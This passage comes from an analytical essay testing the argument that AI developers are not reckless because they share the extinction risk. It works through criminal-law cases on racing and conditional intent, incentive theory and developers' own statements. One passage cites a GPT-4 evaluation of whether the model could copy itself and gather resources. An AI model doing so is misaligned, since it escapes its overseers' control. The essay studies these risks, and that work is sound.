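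Wilkins's contrast between luck and skill also applies to the public. Developers can influence how their work turns out, as a racer can by driving well. For people with no part in the work, the outcome is as much a matter of luck as the bullet's position was for Britch. Unlike Britch, who chose to pick up the gun, they did not choose the risk.

The racing cases also bear on the claim that if one company stops, another will build the system anyway. Courts have held racers responsible for harm to bystanders their own cars never hit, because each driver encourages the other. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape blame just because a rival's system caused the catastrophe. Withdrawing at the last moment would not necessarily help either. McFadden claimed to have withdrawn before the crash, but the Supreme Court of Iowa found that, even if he had begun to slow down, Sulgrove would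 have had only a few seconds to notice and do the same.

All these comparisons are limited because a drag race has almost no benefit to weigh against a death, so no judge had to ask whether the race was worth the danger. If the benefits of AI do justify the risk, as developers say, then developers are not reckless, however many bystanders they endanger. But that defence, like the surgeon's, would not depend on whether they shared the risk.

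## Does risking one's own life show that one did not accept the deaths of others?

The American judges seldom mentioned the danger to the defendant because it had little legal relevance. A person can be reckless even if he feels sure that all will go well. In South Africa, Germany and the Netherlands, however, whether a driver is guilty of an intentional killing can depend on whether he had accepted the possibility that someone would die. A driver's obvious reply to that charge is that the crash might have killed him too.

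### Accepting a death, or trusting that it won't happen

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) clearly states the test for conditional intent in *4 StR 399/17* (2018). The person must recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result of what he is doing, and he must approve of it or at least resign himself to it for the sake of his goal, even if he finds it unwelcome. In conscious negligence, the person also foresees that death is possible but does not accept it, because he trusts, seriously and not just vaguely, that it will not happen.

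Suppose a farmer burns stubble beside a road, knowing the smoke could blind a driver. If he has watched the wind all morning and is convinced it will carry the smoke away from the road, he is at most consciously negligent. If he thinks the smoke may well drift across the road, but lights the fire anyway because he wants the field clear by evening, he has accepted whatever happens to the driver.

In Germany, whether a person accepted the deaths of others can determine whether he is guilty of murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence, or negligent killing, which carries at most five years. Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf explain in *Developments in German Criminal Law* (2021) that German law has no category of recklessness between intent and negligence. They add that both conditional intent and conscious negligence would count as recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*, which does not require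 a court to decide whether the person accepted the result. A driver who convinces a German court that he never accepted anyone's death can therefore still be reckless under the Code.

### Ten children at a level crossing

On 25 August 2010, Jacob Humphreys was driving fourteen children to school in a minibus near Cape Town. He had worked on the railways for nearly 26 years and had driven the same school route for almost ten. At a level crossing, cars had stopped for the flashing red lights. Humphreys overtook them in the lane for oncoming traffic, passing the lowered boom, and a train hit the minibus. Ten of the children died and the other four were seriously injured. Humphreys spent five days in hospital.

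The Western Cape High Court convicted him of ten murders and four attempted murders and sentenced him to 20 years in prison. *One moment of extreme irresponsibility* (Van der Merwe, 2013) reports that the trial judge compared him to a man who throws someone into a cage of hungry lions and said he had acted almost like someone playing Russian roulette.

In *Humphreys v The State* (2013), Humphreys's lawyers argued before South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal that the manoeuvre was so plainly suicidal that he could not have been conscious of what he was doing. Judge Brand, writing for a unanimous court, called this argument confused. Humphreys had carried out the same manoeuvre twice before, so he evidently knew what he was doing. But Brand then used the danger to Humphreys in a different argument.

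Brand began with foresight. Anyone in his right mind would see that ignoring the lights and the boom might lead to a collision with a train, and that a collision might kill the passengers. Nothing suggested that Humphreys was an exception, so Brand inferred that he had in fact foreseen the deaths.

Brand found it harder to say that Humphreys had accepted them. The trial judge had found that he went ahead "reckless" as to the consequences, and Brand thought the word had caused confusion. South African judges sometimes use it to mean that a person has taken a death into the bargain, but it can also mean gross carelessness, of which Humphreys was plainly guilty. On whether he had accepted the deaths, Brand reasoned roughly as follows:

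1. Humphreys foresaw a crash that might kill his passengers, so he must have foreseen that it might kill him.
2. If he had accepted their deaths, he must have accepted his own.
3. Nothing suggested that he valued his life less than the average person does, so he had not accepted his own death.
4. He therefore had not accepted the crash or the deaths of the children.

Humphreys "took a risk which he thought would not materialise". Brand found further support for this conclusion in the two earlier crossings. The manoeuvre was also physically possible, since the train reached the crossing about a minute after the boom came down.

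The weakest step in the argument is the inference that someone who values his life has not accepted his death. Brand treated acceptance as indifference about whether one lives or dies, but people who strongly want to live can accept a chance of dying. A patient who agrees to an operation with a one-in-ten chance of killing her may dread it and write her will the night before. She has come to terms with the possibility, and that would count as acceptance under the German test, which allows the outcome to be unwelcome. Brand also assumed that Humphreys expected to share his passengers' fate, though he survived the crash that killed ten of them.

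The judges still found him guilty of ten counts of culpable homicide, the South African offence of killing by negligence, in place of murder, and cut his sentence to eight years. They set aside the attempted murder convictions because South African law has no offence of attempted culpable homicide. Brand called the driving "a flagrant disregard for the safety of others", and thought it infinitely worse because parents who had no other way of getting their children to school had trusted him with the children's lives. The judges therefore accepted the inference from his risking his own life, but still found the disregard for others that the shared-risk argument is supposed to rule out.

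Some of the criticism concerned the earlier crossings. Shone (2013) complained in *Is the best defence re-offence?* that the best defence to a murder charge might now be having behaved just as badly before. Van der Merwe, who defends the ruling, concedes that it may seem unfair to help only drivers who regularly take such risks and get away with them. He replies that intent depends on what the accused actually believed. That is surely right, since a man can become sincerely confident through luck, but the inference then favours people who have grown used to danger over people who are still frightened by it.

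Carstens, in *Revisiting the relationship between dolus eventualis and luxuria*, welcomes the clear line that Brand drew between conditional intent and conscious negligence (*luxuria*). But he finds the judgment piecemeal because it did not settle whether someone can be both intentional and negligent about the same death. He also warns against treating other drivers' murder convictions as suspect, since each case depends on its own facts.

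The Dutch Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way in its "Porsche" judgment of 1996. A drunk driver had been speeding and running red lights. He broke off several attempts to overtake, then tried again and hit an oncoming car head-on, killing people inside it. The court quashed his conviction for intentional homicide. It thought it unlikely that he had accepted a considerable chance of dying himself, and the abandoned attempts suggested that he had expected the last one to succeed.

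In California, by contrast, the majority in *Watson* had counted a driver's braking against him. The two decisions can be reconciled because a driver who brakes, or drops back behind the car in front, both knows about the danger and wants to avoid it. The California judges mainly asked what the driver knew, while the Dutch judges mainly asked what he was prepared to accept, so similar behaviour could count against a driver in California and in his favour in the Netherlands.

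### A race through Berlin

At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two men whom the German press calls Hamdi H. and Marvin N. raced along Berlin's Kurfürstendamm, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. They drove through a red light at a junction where buildings hid the side street, H. at 160 to 170 km/h and N. at 139 to 149. H. hit a car that was crossing on green and killed its driver, according to DW's *Murder verdict partially upheld in Berlin car race death* (2020). Both racers escaped with slight injuries.

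In February 2017 the Berlin Regional Court convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to life in prison, the first such verdict against street racers in Germany. The judges gave no weight to the danger to the men themselves. They reasoned that people who drive such heavy, powerful cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle, and put any risk to themselves out of their minds.

Legal scholars disagreed about the verdict. Puppe (2017), in *Tödliches Autorennen auf dem Kurfürstendamm*, agreed that a racer in this position could be guilty of an intentional killing. Davaanyam and colleagues report that Michael Kubiciel and Elisa Hoven compared the race to Russian roulette, with each red light another pull of the trigger because the drivers could not see whether another car was coming.

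Opponents replied that anyone who accepted a fatal crash must also have accepted his own death, so the racers would have needed a "conditional suicidal intent". They found this implausible because racers want to win, and most do not take the steps that someone who seriously expected to die might take, such as fastening a seat belt or contacting family beforehand.

This reply is less damaging than it sounds. Atencio and Marshall, the Boston roulette players, presumably hoped to live, but they had obviously accepted the chance of dying. If racing through a blind junction really resembles Russian roulette, it is not absurd to say that the racers accepted that chance too. It matters more whether they had anything besides luck to rely on. Humphreys had about a minute to cross the tracks and had done it before, whereas a roulette player has no comparable reason to trust that the chamber is empty.

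The BGH quashed both convictions in March 2018, partly because the Regional Court had found only that the men accepted someone's death by the time they entered the junction, when it was too late to stop. Intent that forms after the last chance to act cannot support a conviction for an intentional killing.

The BGH also rejected the Regional Court's treatment of self-endangerment. The judges wrote that a person who endangers himself can still intend to kill, but that a driver who knows he is in danger may well be trusting that nobody will be harmed. How strongly the danger to himself suggests such trust depends on what he is driving and what he might hit. A motorcyclist who might collide with a lorry has more to fear than a car driver who might hit a pedestrian. The judges knew of no general truth about how safe drivers of powerful cars feel, and the Regional Court had no adequate evidence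 about how safe these two felt. It had also contradicted itself by finding both that the men accepted that N.'s passenger might die and that N., sitting beside her, felt perfectly safe.

On the same day, the BGH ruled on the case of a motorcyclist in Bremen who had killed a pedestrian. He had reached 150 km/h where the limit was 50 (Safferling, *Der Motorrad Raser*, 2018). The court dismissed both his appeal and the prosecution's, so his conviction for negligent killing stood (BGH, *Fahrlässige Tötung im Straßenverkehr*, 2018).

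In March 2019 a different chamber of the Berlin court convicted H. and N. of murder again and gave a more careful account of their thinking. H. had seen the red light from about 250 metres away, when he could still have braked, but he accelerated. He foresaw that he might hit the side of a crossing car and kill the people in it. He expected only minor injuries himself, because his car had modern safety equipment and would hit the other car front-first.

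H. appealed again and lost. The BGH held in *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020) that if the driver had foreseen the crash that happened, only his view of his own danger in that crash mattered. A driver might accept hitting a pedestrian while trusting that he would not collide with a lorry, so it was irrelevant whether H. had also imagined crashes that would have been worse for him.

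It was important evidence that H. was not wearing a seat belt, and never did. Opponents of the first verdict had taken racers' failure to wear seat belts as a sign that they expected no crash, whereas the judges accepted that H. felt safe even if there was one. A driver who trusts that there will be no crash also trusts that nobody will be hurt, but one who trusts only that he will survive a crash may be prepared for others to die.

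H. also believed he was a superb driver who could always stop or swerve in time. The BGH held that this belief could not help his defense, because he knew that at such a speed he could not react to a car coming out of the side street. He had knowingly given up control, so he had no basis for trusting in his skill.

It also did not help H. that he had nothing to gain from a crash. He knew that a collision would cost him the race, but N. had the faster car and was ahead, so H. could win only by taking an extreme risk. The judges saw no error in the finding that he wanted to win so much that he was ultimately indifferent to the other possible consequences. This bears directly on the online commenter's argument that Altman and Amodei would have no use for a fortune once they were dead. A person may accept an outcome that would ruin his own plans, as a crash would have ruined H.'s, if he thinks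 they cannot succeed without risking it.

The BGH quashed N.'s conviction a second time, because agreeing to a race is not the same as jointly accepting a killing. His third trial ended in 2021 with a conviction for attempted murder and a 13-year sentence, and the BGH upheld the verdict in 2022. Critics of the first judgment had warned that finding conditional intent in such cases would lead to attempted murder convictions for racers who killed nobody, as it did for N. H.'s last challenge, a constitutional complaint, failed in December 2022 (BVerfG, *2 BvR 1404/20*, 2022).

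In *Anmerkung*, a comment on the first four Berlin rulings, Kubiciel doubts that any verdict could have been fully convincing, because the judges were applying unclear standards to behaviour that is hard to explain rationally. He has a point, since a man who accelerates toward a red light to impress acquaintances may have no settled attitude to anyone's death, including his own.

### Developers who have put a number on the danger

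The judges were trying to work out what a person's own danger shows about his state of mind, and the shared-risk argument assumes an answer to the same question. The law of conditional intent was not written for AI developers, however, and this comparison does not suggest that they are guilty of murder.

In one respect a developer has a better case than H. did, because nobody can expect to survive human extinction, whereas a driver can expect an airbag to save him from a crash that kills someone else. If a developer foresees extinction, he foresees his own death, as Brand thought Humphreys did. But a developer might trust that AI will not kill everyone while accepting that it may help someone start an epidemic, a smaller disaster that he would probably survive. By the BGH's reasoning in 2020, his exposure to extinction would then show nothing about his attitude to the epidemic.

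Even if the inference succeeds and a developer has not accepted anyone's death, he is in Humphreys's position, aware of a lethal risk and trusting that it won't materialise. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he may still be reckless. The inference rebuts the accusation that developers have accepted killing everyone, but few critics make that accusation. The more common one is that developers know of an unjustifiable danger and carry on, which can be true even if they have not accepted anyone's death.

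The inference depends on the developer trusting that all will go well. Brand had to work out what Humphreys was thinking from the circumstances, because Humphreys claimed to remember nothing after he joined the queue at the crossing. Developers have said what they think, which is better evidence than the fact that they could die too. Amodei's professed faith in humanity's ability to prevail is a sign of trust, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% makes it hard to say he thinks extinction won't happen.

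A stated probability does not settle whether someone has accepted the outcome, though. Two patients may hear the same figure from a surgeon, and one may write her will while the other refuses to think about dying. Someone who gives a high figure may not have accepted the outcome, since he may be spending his days trying to lower the risk. If naming a substantial risk and continuing to work were enough for acceptance, developers who spoke candidly about the risk would look guiltier than those who said little.

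A better test is what the trust is based on. Developers have released one model after another without killing everyone, much as Humphreys had crossed safely before. But he had already done the same thing twice, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the developers' record is much weaker evidence that building one will go well. By Hubinger's account, Anthropic still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, so anyone there who trusts that it will go well must be trusting that somebody will find a plan in time, or that the companies will stop if nobody does. That trust has some basis, because the companies can still stop, as H. could when he first saw the red light. It would be more convincing if the developer who held it could say what would make him stop.

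The inference can also count against an AI developer. Brand's argument works because the driver and his passengers face the same crash, so he cannot accept it for them while refusing it for himself. By the same logic, a developer who has accepted his own death in an AI catastrophe and keeps building has accepted everyone else's. That makes his readiness to die alarming, though it would be admirable if he were risking only his own life.

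Elon Musk said he had somewhat reconciled himself to AI's arrival even if it turned out badly. A developer who says this may only be resigned to something he thinks he cannot prevent, because he is convinced that superintelligence will come whatever he does. Conditional intent requires that he accept the deaths as a possible result of his own act. To tell whether he does, one would have to know whether he thinks his own work makes the catastrophe any more likely.

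## Does a developer's own exposure give evidence of caution, or a reason for it?

A developer who has partly accepted a bad outcome may still want to live, and that could make him careful. In the driving cases, judges asked after a crash what the driver had been thinking. Defenders of the shared-risk argument also predict how people will behave when their own lives are at risk. If the wish to survive reliably makes developers cautious, the public has some protection even from developers who care about nobody else.

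### Skin in the game

People have "skin in the game" when they stand to lose something from a risk themselves. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, turn the phrase into a moral rule that anyone whose action might harm others should have to suffer some of the damage if it does. Their main example is Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, under which a builder died if his house collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows far more about the house than the buyer or the inspector does, and can hide bad work most easily in the foundation, but the penalty gives him a strong reason to build it properly.

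They also work out what happens without such a penalty. Suppose a fund manager takes a share *s* of the profit in every good period, pays nothing toward losses, and loses his position after the first bad period. If *F* is the chance that a period is good and *G* is the average profit in a good period, he can expect to earn roughly

*s* × *G* × *F* / (1 − *F*).

The formula does not include the size of the loss. Its last part equals 9 when *F* is 0.9 and 99 when *F* is 0.99. The manager therefore earns eleven times as much by making losses ten times rarer. Because his clients bear the losses, this holds even if each one becomes a thousand times larger.

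A developer who would die in an AI catastrophe has better incentives than this manager, because the rare disaster would harm him too. That gives him a reason to look for hidden dangers, which a developer with a safe bunker would lack. This is the strongest point for the shared-risk argument, and it doesn't require developers to be good people.

Taleb and Sandis think exposure also protects the public by removing bad risk-takers. A dangerous driver eventually crashes and stops killing others. Survivors can also learn from a risk-taker's death. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and his apprentice went on to develop better precautions. If a developer's mistake killed everyone, no one would be left to benefit in either way.

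Taleb and Sandis claim only that skin in the game is necessary, and say it is "perhaps not sufficient". They acknowledge research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and end up taking more risk. They also want a stricter rule for dangers that could bring down a whole system, under which some people should never make certain decisions. Someone who relies on them to defend AI developers therefore has to explain why developers are the right people to decide whether to impose a catastrophic risk on others.

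### A dagger on the steering wheel

In the early 1970s, some economists at Virginia Tech were discussing whether the government should require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in cars. Their colleague Gordon Tullock came out of his office and told them they had it wrong. As his former student Richard McKenzie recalls in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, he argued that safer cars would encourage reckless driving and kill more pedestrians. To save lives, the government should fix a dagger to every steering wheel, with its tip an inch from the driver's chest. (The story has many supposed originators, though McKenzie is fairly confident that it began with Tullock that day.)

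One of the economists jokingly objected that a driver about to hit a pedestrian would then accelerate, because a faster car would jolt less on impact. Danger to the driver protects other people only when the safest action for him is also the safest for them. A developer who fears that a careless rival will kill him might likewise accelerate, hoping to build superintelligence first.

Researchers can test Tullock's underlying claim that people take more risks when they feel safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers drove more dangerously in response. He argued that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. McKenzie says that this research proved Tullock right, but most later studies do not support so large an effect.

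*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to use for predictions. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and found that cars subject to the rules killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists, and fewer of their own occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some riskier driving, but the benefits of the equipment appeared to far outweigh it.

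Seat-belt laws provide a cleaner test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for Peltzman's theory. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis with another 22 years of data. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths inside cars. Most estimates showed no change in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, although a few showed a rise.

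Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most crash research cannot show how drivers respond to their own safety. Police reports omit the crashes that careful drivers avoided, and participants in laboratory studies face no real danger. This criticism is less damaging to the study by Anderson and colleagues, which compared death rates across whole states.

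If giving drivers more protection barely changes the danger to pedestrians, taking some away may not make pedestrians much safer either. That doesn't refute Tullock, since a dagger would change a driver's chances far more than a seat belt does. Extinction is closer to the dagger in this respect, but the driver would see the dagger every time he braked, whereas a developer may work for years without feeling that his life is in danger.

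Even a small Peltzman effect could matter in AI. Suppose a developer is willing to build superintelligence once he thinks the chance of dying is below 10%. He puts it at 12%, so he waits. A new safety technique then lowers it to 9%, and he goes ahead. The technique has made the system safer, but everyone now faces a 9% risk from a system he would not otherwise have built yet.

### One life among eight billion

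A person who considers only his own survival takes too little care, because most of the harm falls on others. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver and his three passengers. The offer is plainly reckless, even though the driver is one of the four people at risk.

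An AI developer's share is much smaller than a quarter. Suppose that by joining the race to build superintelligence, he adds one percentage point to the chance that all eight billion people die. His own expected loss is 0.01 × 1, or one hundredth of a life, while the total expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. If he considers only himself, he will join whenever he thinks the money, the fame and the interest of the work are worth an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. People who climb Everest accept a risk of roughly that size for the view and the achievement.

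The online commenter pointed out that Altman and Amodei have families, so suppose the developer values the lives of twenty relatives and friends as highly as his own. His expected loss rises to 0.21 of a life, which still leaves out almost all of the 80 million expected deaths.

For most employees, the personal stake is even smaller. An engineer might add only a thousandth of a percentage point to the danger, which for her is about the same as an average American's risk of dying on the roads in a month. She could reasonably ignore that risk if it affected nobody else, but across eight billion people it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

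The same gap affects how much a developer will give up for safety. Suppose six more months of testing would cut the risk by one percentage point but let a competitor take the lead. In expectation, the delay saves a hundredth of a life if he counts only his own, and 80 million lives if he counts everyone's. He could be rational, eager to live and honest about the odds, and still refuse a delay that everyone else would have excellent reason to demand. A developer's wish to survive therefore cannot replace concern for other people, though developers may have that concern too.

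### When others are already racing

The commenter inferred that developers must think the danger is small, since they are exposed to it themselves. How much we can infer from their exposure depends on what would happen to them if they stopped. In each row below, the developer dies if the catastrophe occurs, and the percentages are his own estimates of how likely the catastrophe is.

| How the developer sees his position | Risk if he stays out | Risk if he joins | Effect of joining on his own risk |
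|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build it | 0% | 21% | 21 points higher |
| Rivals are already building it | 20% | 21% | 1 point higher |
| Rivals are building it and he would make it safer | 20% | 18% | 2 points lower |

If nobody else would build superintelligence, a developer who joins accepts a 21% chance of death that he could have avoided entirely. Most people who want to live would refuse, so his willingness to go ahead would be good evidence that he thinks the real figure is much lower. But if rivals have already created a 20% risk, staying out lowers his chance of death by only one percentage point, so he could join for a good salary even if he thinks the whole enterprise is horribly dangerous.

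The developer's exposure is therefore evidence of the difference he thinks he makes, but only weak evidence of how safe he thinks the project is. Similarly, a passenger who stays on a ship in a storm has not shown that he trusts the captain, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Several developers may reason this way at once. If ten companies each add two percentage points to the chance of killing everyone, together they create a 20% chance, yet each can correctly say that most of the risk would remain if it withdrew. All their leaders would be safer if every company stopped. Their fear of death gives them a much stronger reason to want an agreement to stop than to stop alone.

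Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks many of them are in this position. According to Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026), he said in February that he believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone because their investors would fire them. He added that some had told him so privately. His account is secondhand, and an executive has an obvious motive for saying that he has no choice. But if Russell is right, an executive who stays in his job has not shown that he thinks the work is safe. If he resigned, he would lose his job and his chance of survival would hardly change, since his successor would continue the work.

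### Why informed people carry on

Häggström considers why leaders of AI companies continue, and rejects the suggestion that they do not know about the danger. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023. He offers four other explanations, and thinks all of them contribute:

1. They believe that someone else will build it if they do not.
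2. They believe it matters for humanity that their company gets there first.
3. Their companies have a macho confidence that they can handle the problem.
4. They face short-term commercial pressures.

Only the third suggests that developers think the danger is small. A developer moved by any of the others could continue his work even if he believed it was extremely dangerous to himself as well as to others. Häggström stresses that explaining someone's conduct does not automatically excuse it. He compares combining the first and fourth to always choosing the selfish option when everyone would do better by cooperating.

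Confidence can also be sincere and badly mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a discussion of developers' motives on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that clever people have often harmed themselves with things they thought safe. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was harmless. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, doubted that the evidence showed cigarettes caused lung cancer. He smoked, which was good evidence that he believed what he said but no evidence that he was right.

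A few memorable cases cannot show how common this self-deception is, because people rarely collect stories about inventors whose precautions worked. But they do show that people can deceive themselves about a risk even when they are exposed to it. Exposure may even make self-deception worse, because people with something to lose from the truth may try harder to avoid seeing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is a stranger case, because many developers admit the danger. They suggest that people in the field have grown used to odds that would horrify a bridge engineer, who typically aims for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They also suspect that some developers accept the arguments in the abstract without expecting anything terrible to happen to them. They acknowledge that this is guesswork about other people's minds, and they are committed opponents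 of the companies. But it would explain why a stated risk of 10% or more does not seem to frighten people the way a 10% chance of cancer would.

By his own account, fear slowed Elon Musk's work on AI until he came to believe that stopping would not help. In remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares date to June 2025, he described "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real. He then concluded that development was happening whether or not he took part, and decided he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator.

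Musk made his remark about having "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome slightly later, although their page runs the two together. He made it during the livestream in which his company xAI introduced its Grok 4 model, late on Wednesday 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). For context, PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) reports Musk saying that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

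It would be unfair to treat Musk's offhand comment at a product launch as his considered view on life and death. Still, he was describing curiosity about an event that might be terrible, and curiosity gives a person a motive to hurry. The reasoning in his June remark also has a gap. AI may be coming whatever he does, but adding another large company to the race could still change the chance of catastrophe.

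Many developers would say that these explanations leave out their best reason: a careful builder lowers the total risk. They argue that a cautious company at the front can study the most capable systems directly, invent safety methods for its rivals to copy, and show governments what to require. If its caution removes three percentage points of risk and the extra competition adds one, the total falls from 20% to 18%, as in the last row of the table. The company's joining then saves 160 million expected lives and improves its staff's own chances of survival.

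Someone who believed those figures would have good reason to join, and reducing a danger that others have created is not reckless. But if the company's caution removes one percentage point and the competition adds three, the total rises to 22%, and joining adds 160 million expected deaths. The staff would be just as exposed as in the first case and could be just as sincere. Whether joining reduces the risk depends on two numbers that nobody can measure well, and the people estimating them are judging their own carefulness.

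The companies' history gives some reason for doubt. DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. As Häggström recounts, OpenAI's founders acted partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI later arose from similar distrust of OpenAI. These founders cannot all have been the most careful people available. Even if each new company had been more careful than the last, it would still have added a competitor.

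A developer's actions are a better test of the careful-builder claim than the fact that he would die too. Some developers say that China will otherwise build superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that someone who sincerely dreaded both outcomes would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. A careful builder would also share useful safety methods with his rivals and welcome limits that bound his own company. A developer who does these things deserves credit, and would deserve just as much if he were immune to the catastrophe.

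Others accept the risk because of the benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who thinks the current risk is far higher, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases, yet a developer who asked before each one whether he would risk his own life might say yes every time.

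### When physicists judged a danger they shared

Like AI developers, some physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether their own work might kill everyone, including themselves. They worried that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere. Project physicists had begun calculating the chances by 1942, and the first bomb was exploded in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the analysis in a report dated 1946. They found ignition very unlikely, but ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".

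Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, called for further research, and released it anyway. Häggström presents the physicists as going ahead despite their own caveat, but that caveat appears in a report written a year after the test. His broader point still holds, because the physicists were confident but not certain before the test.

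The episode gives the shared-risk argument some support. The physicists took a bizarre-sounding danger seriously and tried to calculate it, as one would hope of people whose own lives were at stake. But nobody can tell how much of that care came from fear for themselves rather than concern for everyone else. They also had a strong reason to accept a reassuring answer, because they had a war to win.

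In 1999, physicists reviewed fears that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. They found the danger negligible, partly because cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group calculated that the chance of disaster over ten years was less than one in 50 million. Later reviews of CERN's Large Hadron Collider were similarly reassuring.

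The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2000 that the one-in-50-million limit was less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people then alive, it allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths, a great many for a physics experiment. Kent was questioning the standard of proof, not claiming that the collider was dangerous, and the reviewers also had theoretical arguments for its safety. He wanted scientists to agree on an acceptable limit before building such machines, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

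Everyone had a stake in the Earth's survival, so Kent must have thought that this shared interest was not enough to make the reviewers impartial. His figures show why. A one-in-50-million chance of death over ten years would give a physicist thinking only of himself little reason to spend even an afternoon working on it, and he might well run a greater risk driving to the laboratory.

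## Is it enough to value other people's lives as one values one's own?

A developer who cared only about his own survival would take far too little care, but few people are that selfish. Most developers would say they care about everyone else too, and their defenders can point to the shared danger as proof. Someone who builds superintelligence would die along with everyone else if it went wrong, unlike a man who builds a chemical works beside a town and lives fifty miles away.

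According to the equal-regard argument, recklessness is a failure to give other people's interests the weight they deserve. On this view, a developer who takes the same chance with his own life as with theirs gives their lives the same weight as his own. Nobody can fairly ask for more, since even the Golden Rule requires people only to treat others as they would want to be treated. If this is right, he is not reckless, however great the danger.

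### Recklessness as insufficient concern

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defend the first step in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse. They think people deserve punishment for showing insufficient concern for others' interests, and they would replace the *Model Penal Code*'s four mental states with recklessness alone. As Simons explains in his review of the book, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), all that would then matter is how likely the person thinks the harm is and his reasons for risking it. He may act only if the good he is pursuing outweighs the risk to others, after allowing for the chance that he won't achieve it.

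In the chapter *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Ferzan argue that deciding whether a risk is substantial enough to be reckless requires asking whether it is justifiable. They think taking even a small risk can be reckless if the reason is bad enough, and they count a thrill as a frivolous reason.

Under this test, a person's own estimate of the odds counts but his own valuation of life does not, so placing little value on life doesn't excuse him for risking other people's. Under the proposed jury instruction, jurors would consider the risk as the person perceived it and weigh it against the force of his reasons. Simons objects that the instruction doesn't specify which reasons justify which risks. That would be a serious gap in the case of AI, where people disagree about whether faster cures for disease could justify any chance of extinction at all.

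"Insufficient concern" can describe an attitude, such as callousness toward the victim, or it can simply mean taking a risk without good enough reason. The equal-regard argument is about attitudes, but Alexander and Ferzan mostly use the phrase in the second sense. In one of their examples, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe, of whom she is very fond, and kills him. They say that her choice to play showed culpable indifference to human life, even if she is devastated by his death. It is unclear from Simons's account of the example whether Darla ever takes a turn herself, but it would probably make no difference, because the test concerns the risk to Abe and her reasons for imposing it.

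Simons points out that they use the phrase to describe an attitude when they say that someone who has more time to reflect, and still chooses to endanger others, shows less concern for those people. This counts against developers, who have had years to think about extinction. But a developer who has spent those years trying to make AI safer has shown more concern than one who has spent them thinking about how much money he could make.

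Findlay Stark's *Culpable Carelessness* (2016) gives attitudes a larger role. In a doctoral thesis of the same title, Stark (2011) notes that theorists who disagree about responsibility and punishment still agree that culpability means insufficient concern for others. According to Sarch's *Review of Findlay Stark, Culpable Carelessness* (2017), the book defines a reckless person as someone who believes that his act carries a specific, substantial risk and is "unmoved by the belief" in circumstances that show him to be "insufficiently motivated by the interests of others". A developer could truthfully reply that the risk does move him. He would still have to show that it moves him enough, and Stark's definition does not set that standard by how much the developer cares about himself.

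In *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, Stark (2019) discusses someone who believes he is taking others into danger along with himself. The example, borrowed from the criminal law scholar Paul Robinson, is about a law professor, whom Stark names Kasper. Television reports make Israel look like a war zone, but Kasper is so keen to attend a conference in Tel Aviv that he takes his children there anyway. The violence turns out to be in Ramallah, and the children were never in danger.

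Robinson assumes that most people would not want Kasper convicted of reckless endangerment. His reason is that Kasper only mistakenly believed he had put the children in danger. Neither Robinson nor Stark, when setting out the case, gives Kasper any credit for going with the children. Stark proposes that recklessness should normally require a *reasonable* belief that one is endangering others. This might help Kasper, but it would help him just as much if he had sent the children alone.

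### When people hold their own lives cheap

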